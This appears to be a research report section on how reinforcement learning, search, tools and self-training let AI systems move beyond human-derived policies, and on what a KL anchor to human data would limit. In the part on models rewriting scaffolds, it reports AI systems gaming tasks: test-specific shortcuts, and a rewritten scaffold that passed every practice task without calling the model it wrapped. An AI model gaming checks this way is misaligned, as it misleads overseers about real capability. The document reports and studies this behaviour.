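The results of reinforcement learning depended heavily on what the models had learned from people. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning did better on the puzzles afterwards, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Further reinforcement learning also helped more when models had been pretrained on more data. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

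Two other studies suggest that a model must have the basic skills before reinforcement learning begins. In controlled tests, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) found real improvements in reasoning only where pretraining had supplied the underlying skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that teaching missing skills after pretraining took about as much training as pretraining itself.

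Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because training can sharpen individual steps and still make possible a whole solution that the base model would practically never have produced. Whether an anchor would block the new ability depends on whether it limits each step or the whole task. In the 50-step example, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 99% adds only about 0.64 nats per step, but about 32 nats over the whole task.

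### How far the results carry over to frontier models

These studies tested small models, usually after short training runs. Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for only 100 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would take models beyond their base versions. They also suggest that agents that act repeatedly in an environment might learn from experiences that pretraining text doesn't contain.

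There are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to add more new abilities to frontier models. A stronger base model has more skills to combine, and its tasks can be long enough that small gains in reliability matter a great deal. In the chess experiments, the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning also rose with total computing. Shen and colleagues estimate that this share grows from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, though these experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run.

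Training recipes for frontier models also combine several sources of improvement. GLM-5's recipe, for example, used both model-written demonstrations and reinforcement learning on problems that the previous model rarely or never solved. Evidence from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that such problems are the most likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve. But comparing the finished model with its base version would not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the demonstrations.

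The pass@k test becomes harder to use at this scale. Outsiders usually can't get the base version of a closed model, and hundreds of attempts at a task that takes hours would be expensive. A base model might also fail every attempt at an agent's task just because it doesn't use the required format for tool calls. Even if a frontier system solves a problem that no person has solved, reinforcement learning may not have added a new skill. The solution could combine many familiar steps or depend on searching through a very large number of attempts.

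## How much do search and repeated sampling add to a fixed policy?

Search can make a system far stronger than its policy without changing the policy's weights, as long as something can tell good attempts from bad ones. In Go, search raised one network from roughly the level of a European champion to far beyond any human. Language models also gain, but how much depends on how reliably the system can reject wrong answers.

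### Checking whole attempts and checking each step

In best-of-n, the simplest kind of search, a verifier (a program, model or person that judges attempts) picks one of n complete attempts. The resulting output distribution stays within about ln n nats of the policy's, so finding very unlikely solutions takes too many attempts to be practical. For example, the earlier model that gets each of 50 steps right half the time would need about a quadrillion attempts to complete its task once.

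Now suppose the verifier can judge each step as soon as the model takes it. The system retries a step until it passes and then moves on. Each step needs two tries on average, so the whole task needs about 100. The policy is the same in both cases, but it would almost never have written the finished solution in one attempt. Perfect checks on every step are rare, but even a rough estimate of whether a partial attempt is going well can save a lot of computation.

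### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses such an estimate. For any board position, its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

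Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P and turns to others if the first ones lead to positions with low evaluations. When the search reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates Q and N for every move on the path. After many simulations (1,600 per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds), the program plays a move that it tried often.

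*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured the effect of search in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 200,000 to one, which no match could test. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, but with search it beat a program that had won 60 out of 60 games against top professionals.

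The network was not close to human data, though. It started from random play and never saw a human game. It also owed its own strength to earlier searches. During training, the program played against itself using search, and recorded how often it had tried each move (π) and who eventually won (z). Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities p and its forecast v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π · ln p,

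plus a small charge for large weights. The improved network guided the next round of search, which produced better examples to learn from. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search added at the end. Earlier gains from search were already in the policy, where a KL penalty would have restricted them.

The original AlphaGo is closer to the case of a policy that stays near human data, because its networks learned first from expert human games and then from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that, without any lookahead, these networks matched the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs.

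Go also suits search unusually well because its rules specify exactly what each move does and who has won, but search still needs a good policy to direct it. A reply to the essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that if searching more positions were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. It argues that extra search brings immediate gains that soon level off, after which further progress requires a better model. If so, an anchor that holds back the policy would eventually limit the gains from search too.

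### Search with a penalty for leaving human play

A few game-playing agents test the premise more directly, because their planning penalizes departures from a model of human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, began with chess networks that imitate players of a given rating. The strongest network imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 and predicted 53.2% of their moves, but played hundreds of Elo points below them. Adding a small tree search of 50 simulations per move raised its accuracy to 54.3%. With some settings, the search predicted human moves better than the network alone and also beat it in more than 90% of games.

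Search probably made the network play more like humans because strong players plan ahead, and copying their moves doesn't fully reproduce that planning. But when the search gave much less weight to the network's original policy, accuracy fell to 52.4%, below where it started.

Jacob and colleagues then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. They used the "no-press" version, which forbids conversation. Ordinary tree search doesn't work when everyone moves at once, so they developed an algorithm called piKL-hedge. On each turn, it lists up to 30 likely actions for each player, drawn from a network that imitates humans. It then simulates the turn many times, using another network to estimate the score each combination of actions would lead to. Each player's simulated policy gradually shifts to increase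 its expected score against the others minus λ times its KL divergence from the imitator. Over many rounds, it approaches the form given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the imitator as the reference model. The agent computes this policy during play, not during training.

If one action has an expected score one percentage point higher than another, the algorithm multiplies the first action's relative weight by about 1.1 at λ = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.001.

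At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against copies of the imitator. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on predicting human orders. In a mixed pool of eight agents, where an equal share of the points would be 14.3%, the λ = 0.001 agent averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for an agent that searched without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitator.

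Search added a great deal in the pool, but λ = 0.001 ties the policy only very loosely to the imitator. Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the policy's divergence from the imitator is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. Setting λ to 0.1 kept the agent human-like and still allowed a smaller gain.

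### Diplodocus plays against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) combined this kind of planning with reinforcement learning in an agent called Diplodocus. Its networks learned through self-play, while the human-imitation model used as a reference stayed fixed. The planner modeled players as differing in how closely they follow human habits, and drew a new λ for each player in each round.

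Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Diplodocus-High had trained with a stronger penalty. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
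| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against human imitators | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors were three or four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues say only that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest. During training, Diplodocus-High's network continued to predict human moves well, while networks trained without a penalty drifted from human play.

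Diplodocus is probably the closest real test of whether an anchored system can be strong, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The agent modelled the other players as fairly human, while its own moves were much less constrained. After the opening turn, it chose them with λ = 0.0001, which multiplied an action's odds against an alternative by about 22,000 if the action was worth a tenth of a percentage point more. Its policy also wasn't fixed, since reinforcement learning had changed the network that proposed its moves.

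Human-likeness is also directly useful in Diplomacy, because a player has to cooperate with people and anticipate them. DORA's method produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, but DORA did poorly in games with six humans. A mathematical proof gains nothing from resembling what people expect, so anchoring a policy to human data could do more harm in mathematics.

### Many attempts by one language model

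*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports how much selecting among repeated samples improved the results of o1, an early reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

Voting works only when the right answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. On GPQA science questions, 64 votes raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its biology score fell slightly. On AIME, 64 votes raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%. Using a better policy helped much more there, since o1 scored far higher with a single attempt.

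OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. For each problem, the system wrote many programs and chose 50 to submit, based on the public tests, tests the model wrote and a scoring function. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection strategy, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could evidently write better programs than the ones the system had selected.

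### Evolving a program

Evolutionary search builds new attempts from the best earlier ones, whereas independent sampling does not use what earlier attempts found. It starts with a working program and a function that scores programs. The system puts one or more of the best programs so far into the language model's prompt and asks for a change. It then runs and scores the changed program, and adds it to the collection if it is good or usefully different. This process repeats, often thousands of times.

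In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used Gemini models in this way and found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. The language model's weights can stay the same during such a search, but its input keeps changing. A policy that would almost never write the final program from the original prompt may be quite likely to make the last small change that produces it.

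The anchor is a weak constraint here too, because a reference model given the improved program might well suggest the next change itself. But evolution needs a score that rewards partial progress. If a program has to get much worse before it can get better, the search may discard every intermediate version.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct. The verifier passes all of these, but it also passes 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 that are right and 99 that are wrong, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. Drawing a million attempts gives 10,000 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the odds are the same. In general, if s is the model's success rate and f is the verifier's false-pass rate, the share of accepted answers that are right is

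s / ( s + (1 − s) · f ).

More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. Reducing the false-pass rate to 0.01% does help. Only about one wrong answer in 10,000 attempts then gets through, and an accepted answer is right 99% of the time.

Harder problems need still better verifiers. If only one attempt in a million is correct, a false-pass rate of 0.01% means that about 99% of accepted answers are wrong. Checking twice helps if the two checks make independent mistakes, since two checks that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass only 0.01%. It helps much less if both checks miss the same plausible flaw, which can easily happen when both verifiers are similar language models.

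A tight anchor makes this problem worse because it keeps the success rate low on tasks that people can rarely do, so search has to filter out far more wrong answers. Search is therefore a better substitute for a stronger policy where checking is nearly perfect, as in formal mathematics, than in areas like business strategy, where a bad plan can look convincing for years.

### Search in the discoveries of 2026

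The mathematical results of 2026 combined strong models with extensive search and, in many cases, a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The largest disclosed search was on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question open for about 90 years about whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. In September, an internal OpenAI system proved that it can (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the system ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that formal verification took another 17 hours. If every agent ran throughout, the search took about 100 years of agent time.

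Repetition alone could explain only part of such a success. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. If each had a one in a billion chance, the group's chance would be only one in 100,000. So either a single agent already had a reasonable chance, or the agents made progress by building on one another's work.

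An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, suggests that building on partial results matters. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran thousands of numerical checks. That session didn't settle the hypothesis, but it produced a new lower bound on a related quantity. Like step-by-step checking, the numerical checks could rule out bad ideas long before anyone had a complete proof. But there was only one session of each kind, and the second involved much more work, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

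Not every result needed an enormous search. In August, OpenAI used an internal version of its model Astra to solve ten problems. Willison (2026) notes that the main result on each had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution reportedly cost under $2,000, but Willison points out that this excludes the problems the model failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged such failures, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticises the company for not saying how many there were. Ten successes out of 20 attempts would suggest a much more reliable policy than ten out of 1,000.

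People sometimes did part of the searching or selecting. When OpenAI submitted answers in February to First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, its staff chose some of them from a few attempts. For the ten August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the system with the mathematical arguments and says staff helped write the papers and formalise the proofs. People gave more guidance on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

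That proof is 17 million lines long, more than any human referee could read in a day. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several proof-checking programs. The false-pass rate for formal proofs is close to zero, so a system can search through a huge number of bad attempts with little risk of accepting one.

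However, a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Someone hoping for a faster program would therefore have needed a different check, even though the theorem is true.

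These discoveries are strong evidence that models combined with search can surpass what people have achieved. They are weaker evidence about search with a policy held close to human data, because outsiders don't know how far these internal models have moved from that data. To separate the model's contribution from that of search, we would also need the same model's success rate with one attempt and no helpers, which OpenAI reported for o1.

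### When the policy does its own searching

Even that figure wouldn't completely separate the policy from the search, because reasoning models search within a single attempt. OpenAI says reinforcement learning taught o1 to notice mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. A program outside the model could do the same by comparing several attempts and restarting the bad ones. In o1, the policy does this itself, one token at a time, and the whole process counts as one attempt.

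In Zhang and colleagues' study of small models, the base model's answers to AIME problems averaged 3,248 tokens and used the word "Wait" about 0.3 times each. After reinforcement learning, answers averaged 6,504 tokens and used "Wait" about 5.7 times each. The earlier experiments showed that the word alone doesn't produce the gain, but longer answers leave more room for checking and changing course.

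An anchor does affect this kind of search. Suppose training raises the chance that a model rechecks its work from 1% to 50% at each of twelve points in an answer. The model will then recheck about six times per answer, and the change will add about 19 nats to the policy's measured divergence. An outside program that prompted the model to recheck at the same points would add none, even if the resulting text were identical. Published human solutions usually leave out the dead ends, so a model trained on them may rarely backtrack unless further training or an outside program makes it do so.

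One way to separate the effect of thinking time from that of training is to freeze a trained model and vary only how long it can think. When OpenAI did this with o1, accuracy on AIME rose steadily each time computing time increased by the same multiple. The policy was fixed throughout, but the model could use the extra time at least partly because earlier training had changed that policy.

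## What do tools, memory and surrounding software add?

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that prompts a model, runs its tool calls and stores its notes. It can raise the model's scores greatly without changing its weights. The gains vary widely between models and tasks, and some come only from extra attempts or from tricks that work on one test. Robust gains usually require a policy that already uses the scaffold well, and developers increasingly train their models to do that.

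### An ordinary command with an inhuman result

Suppose someone asks an agent for 2 to the power of 10,000. The model writes `print(2**10000)`, a line any programmer might type, and the interpreter almost instantly returns a number with 3,011 digits. No person could calculate it that fast unaided. If the reference model would write the line half the time, a policy that always writes it is only 0.69 nats away. Program output, including these digits, adds nothing to that distance, and copying the digits into the answer adds almost nothing because the reference model would copy them too.

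Without an interpreter, a policy would have to move much further from the reference model to get the same answer. If the reference model could only guess each digit at random, a policy that always wrote the correct digits would be about 6,900 nats away from it.

Current agents write whole programs for themselves in this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played unfamiliar games without instructions. One setup let it run its own code, and in a maze game with guards it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A human programmer could have written any of these programs, but no player could do the same calculations in their head during a game.

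### Contexts that no person has written

Tool results and notes gradually fill the context, the text the model reads. During the ARC games, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented as it played, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A reference model can assign probabilities to whatever might follow that line, so developers can still calculate a KL penalty. But nobody has continued notes like these, so developers have no human behaviour to check the reference model's probabilities against. The penalty might be too weak, as in the theorem on unprecedented situations, or too strong, as it was for the simulated robots described earlier.

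Working without a human user can also be unfamiliar to a model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, ran GPT-5 without supervision in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. At the end of many runs, the model offered more help even though there was no user. METR suggests that running without any dialogue may put the model in situations unlike those it learned from.

### Early estimates of the gain

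In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted the gains from many such additions into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C and given a tool matches a model trained with a larger amount C′ and no tool, the gain is C′/C. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on other papers' results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain.

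| Addition | Did training change the model? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, but none on translation | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Yes | About 13 on answering questions | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting: examples of step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many tests | Up to 10 times |
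| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | No | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times |

The figure for LATS comes from a comparison in which GPT-3.5 with the agent software beat GPT-4 without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 took ten times as much computing as training GPT-3.5.

Two of these four gains involved some retraining, so they don't show what a fixed policy can do. The retraining used 0.1% or less of the original compute, but even that little can change a model's behaviour substantially. WebGPT is still encouraging for anchoring, because the model learned to browse by imitating human demonstrations. A policy can learn to use a tool and stay close to human data if people have already used that tool.

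Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic is also much narrower than the benefit of 20 times as much training, which would help with many other tasks. And when a bare model can't do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment, the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of training.

### One model in several scaffolds

More recent studies compare the same model in different scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an early example from a forecasting study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software faults with a basic scaffold and 62.2% with a better one.

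According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder set with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

ARC Prize found that memory made a much larger difference. Its standard scaffold let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. A second scaffold used OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, the second scaffold raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. At low effort, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. On games that both scaffolds solved, the second used about half as many tokens, so extra computing can't explain the gain.

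Elaborate software doesn't always help. METR compared scaffolds by the length of the tasks that agents could complete, defined as the time the tasks take people. When METR resampled its results many times, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop of acting and observing in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people usually check in on these products as they work, which nobody did in the tests.

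A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 research-reproduction tasks in each of two scaffolds, but that the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Opus 4.5 must therefore have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, and it solved 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of this difference is probably luck, since two runs in the same scaffold would also differ on some tasks.

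Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models. After allowing for cost and the choice of test, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But nearly all of these comparisons used the same general scaffold as a baseline, and the specialised ones may work well only on the tests they were built for. Some also helped certain models and hurt others.

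### Learning from notes and practice

An agent's memory can improve its work over time while its weights stay the same. OpenAI describes a Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier contexts for a forgotten requirement or test result. Without this feature, repeated summaries can lose details such as why an attempted repair failed.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated board game played mostly with cards. An agent plays the same opening segment many times and can complete up to 21 objectives per game. It can improve only through its notes and the summaries of its earlier context.

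Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. The agents kept using similar decks of cards and rarely explored alternatives. An expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

Newer models learn more from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares agents that play ten games with agents that play two, and scores each agent on the better of its last two games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 earned five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models earned two or three more. Earlier models had gained nothing from the extra games or had done worse. Extending practice to 18 games had little added effect.

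The notes are outside the policy, but the skill of writing and using them is part of it. Nearly the same notes directory that gave the July models no benefit helped the October models complete several more objectives. If an anchor kept a policy from learning that skill, it would also limit what the agent could gain from memory.

Experience can mislead an agent too. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents worked on AI research tasks with and without experience from other tasks. The experience improved more results than it worsened for five models, but worsened more than it improved for Gemini and LongCat.

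### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of a model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six tests and 260 configurations. The single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Teams of independent agents did 70% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

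Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Coordination uses up part of the budget, and a strong agent has less to gain from it. Teams of agents working independently multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the study's statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in performance.

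Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens for reasoning, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29.0% and the debating team averaged 37.0%.

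They also give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. If one agent writes a message based on its context, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. An agent that had the same context and used it perfectly wouldn't need the message. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so dividing the work can still help. The argument doesn't cover teams whose members use tools to collect different information.

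Comparing systems at equal budgets is a fair way to test whether a team's design helps. But these comparisons understate what a fixed policy could achieve with more money, because a developer who can't change the policy can still pay to run more copies of it.

### Scaffolds that models rewrite

Models can now improve scaffolds themselves, in a process much like the evolutionary program search described earlier. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*,

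 a model with fixed weights attempts a set of tasks, groups its failures by cause and proposes small changes to its own scaffold. The software keeps a change if it improves results on at least one of two groups of tasks and worsens neither. The model sees records of its attempts at only one of the groups.

All nine combinations of three models and three tests improved. On the group of terminal tasks whose records the model never saw, GLM-5 rose from 42.9% to 57.1% and MiniMax M2.5 from 40.5% to 61.9%. Many of the changes were simple. For example, GLM-5's new scaffold preserved settings between commands, and MiniMax's prompted the model to create required files earlier. However, the software used both this group and the group whose records the model did see to decide which changes to keep, so neither was a completely independent test. The starting scaffold was also minimal, which left plenty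 of room for improvement.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) started from established scaffolds instead and raised scores by nine or ten points on two tests. A scaffold it improved for one model also raised another model's score by 5.6 points, so at least some of the improvement wasn't specific to the first model.

Making more attempts can work better than rewriting the scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave both approaches the same budget on 89 terminal tasks, using Opus 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.4. With automatic tests to pick the best result, five attempts in the original scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks on average. The rewritten scaffold solved 69.7% with one attempt and 79.0% with five. Without the tests, rewriting scored slightly lower than a single attempt in the original scaffold.

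Rewriting worked better in unfamiliar games that gave frequent feedback. With the same budget, it did 80% better on ARC-AGI-3 than a fixed scaffold in which each attempt built on a summary of the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit rewriting because they leave plenty of room for improvement and require the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied where the gains from rewriting a scaffold come from. They gave the original scaffold as much computing as the rewritten one, to measure the effect of extra computing. They also disabled any test-specific shortcuts they found in the rewritten scaffold. Across 21 cases with clear gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the improvement and extra computing for 14%. At most 32% came from improvements that might be useful elsewhere.

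In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold of a very small model that played a text-based game about household chores. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and completed every practice task, but it never called the small model. Because the ability came from Opus 4.8, an anchor on the small model alone would not have restrained it. The anchor would also have had to apply to the model that wrote the software.

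Ding and colleagues found fewer shortcuts in scaffolds for repairing software. Even so, two of the four models did worse on new repair tasks with scaffolds rewritten by one of the methods than with their original scaffolds.

### When training absorbs the scaffold

Training can teach a policy to do some of what a scaffold does. In 2022, researchers had to prompt models with examples of step-by-step reasoning, but by 2024 reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason that way without being asked. Similarly, an instruction to check the answer adds little if the model already checks it. This may be one reason why METR found no clear benefit from more elaborate software, and why working in teams helps strong agents less.

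Developers can also make a scaffold more valuable by training a model to suit it. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own agent software than in a general scaffold, on only ten scenarios. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, from other companies, also did better in Anthropic's software, by 10.6% and 8.6%, perhaps because their developers had trained them on similar tools. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important, partly because companies can improve a model and its software together. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this view, since one of the strongest models available still gained enormously from software that suited it.

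Training a model to use a scaffold makes it hard to count the scaffold's gain as "outside the policy". Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks alone and 15% with a scaffold. After its developers train it to use that scaffold, it solves 30% alone and 60% with it. Someone who tested only the finished model would credit the scaffold with 30 points, but if an anchor had prevented the training, the scaffold would have added only five.

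Experiments on fixed models may not show how much a scaffold adds when a policy stays close to human data, because the fixed weights may already be far from that data. GLM-5, for example, gained 14 points from a rewritten scaffold, but its developers had already trained it without a KL penalty. To measure the scaffold's effect on a policy that stays close, researchers would have to put the same scaffold around two versions of a model, one trained freely and one kept within a known distance of its human-trained starting point.

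## What happens when models learn from their own output and set their own tasks?

Search and tools can improve a system without changing its policy, but developers can also train the policy on the results. Repeated training on its own best outputs can take a model far from where it started, even if each step is small. The model improves most where something external can check its outputs, and tends to stall where it has to judge them itself. Keeping it close to the original human-trained model would limit this kind of learning, but keeping it close to a regularly updated version of itself would not.

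### Generate, filter, retrain, repeat

In expert iteration, a model attempts many problems, a filter keeps the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The improved model then tries again. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with search supplying the better moves. The best-known version for language models is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and STaR keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. When the model fails, STaR gives it the right answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there, so the model can also learn from some problems it couldn't solve alone.

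Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used a similar loop while building AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. They trained a model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model practised on problems that already had a correct translation, writing out its reasoning as it worked. A version of AlphaProof that used little compute then tried to prove that the model's translation meant the same as the correct one. If it succeeded, they added the model's reasoning and translation to the training data for the next round. The training set grew to about 70,000 examples, most of them written by the model.

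Small steps add up in a loop like this because each round starts from the latest model. Suppose a model writes many answers to a question and is then trained to reproduce the better half, as ranked by a reliable score, in their original relative proportions. Each surviving answer becomes twice as likely, so the new policy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the old one. After ten rounds, only the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution remains, and the policy is about 6.9 nats from the original model.

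Like the other moving limits described earlier, a limit of 0.7 nats per round would allow every one of these steps. The same limit measured from the original model would stop the process after the first round. Retraining the original model in every round, as STaR does, doesn't keep the distance from growing either, because the examples come from the latest version.

The loop also covers this distance with far fewer attempts. Selecting the top 1/1,024 directly takes about 1,024 attempts for each answer kept, while the loop takes two attempts per answer in each of ten rounds, or 20 in all. This assumes the model learns the better half perfectly, which real training only approximates.

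### How much of the training data do models write?

Developers of leading models rarely publish the overall share of model-written data in their training sets, but some report which training stages use it. GLM-5, for instance, was trained on model-written text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Hubert and colleagues give figures for nearly every stage of AlphaProof's training.

| Stage | What AlphaProof learned from | Where it came from |
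|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | Public text |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 proof steps | People, in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | About 80 million formal statements | A model, translating about a million problems from ordinary language |
| More problems for reinforcement learning | About 3,500 formal statements | People |
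| Proofs for reinforcement learning | 10% human proof steps and 90% steps from its own proofs | People and AlphaProof |

There are about 80 statements for each original problem, so the 80 million statements don't represent 80 million new ideas. Some are also mistranslations. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the final translator was right 60% of the time on its first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, so it can be useful practice.

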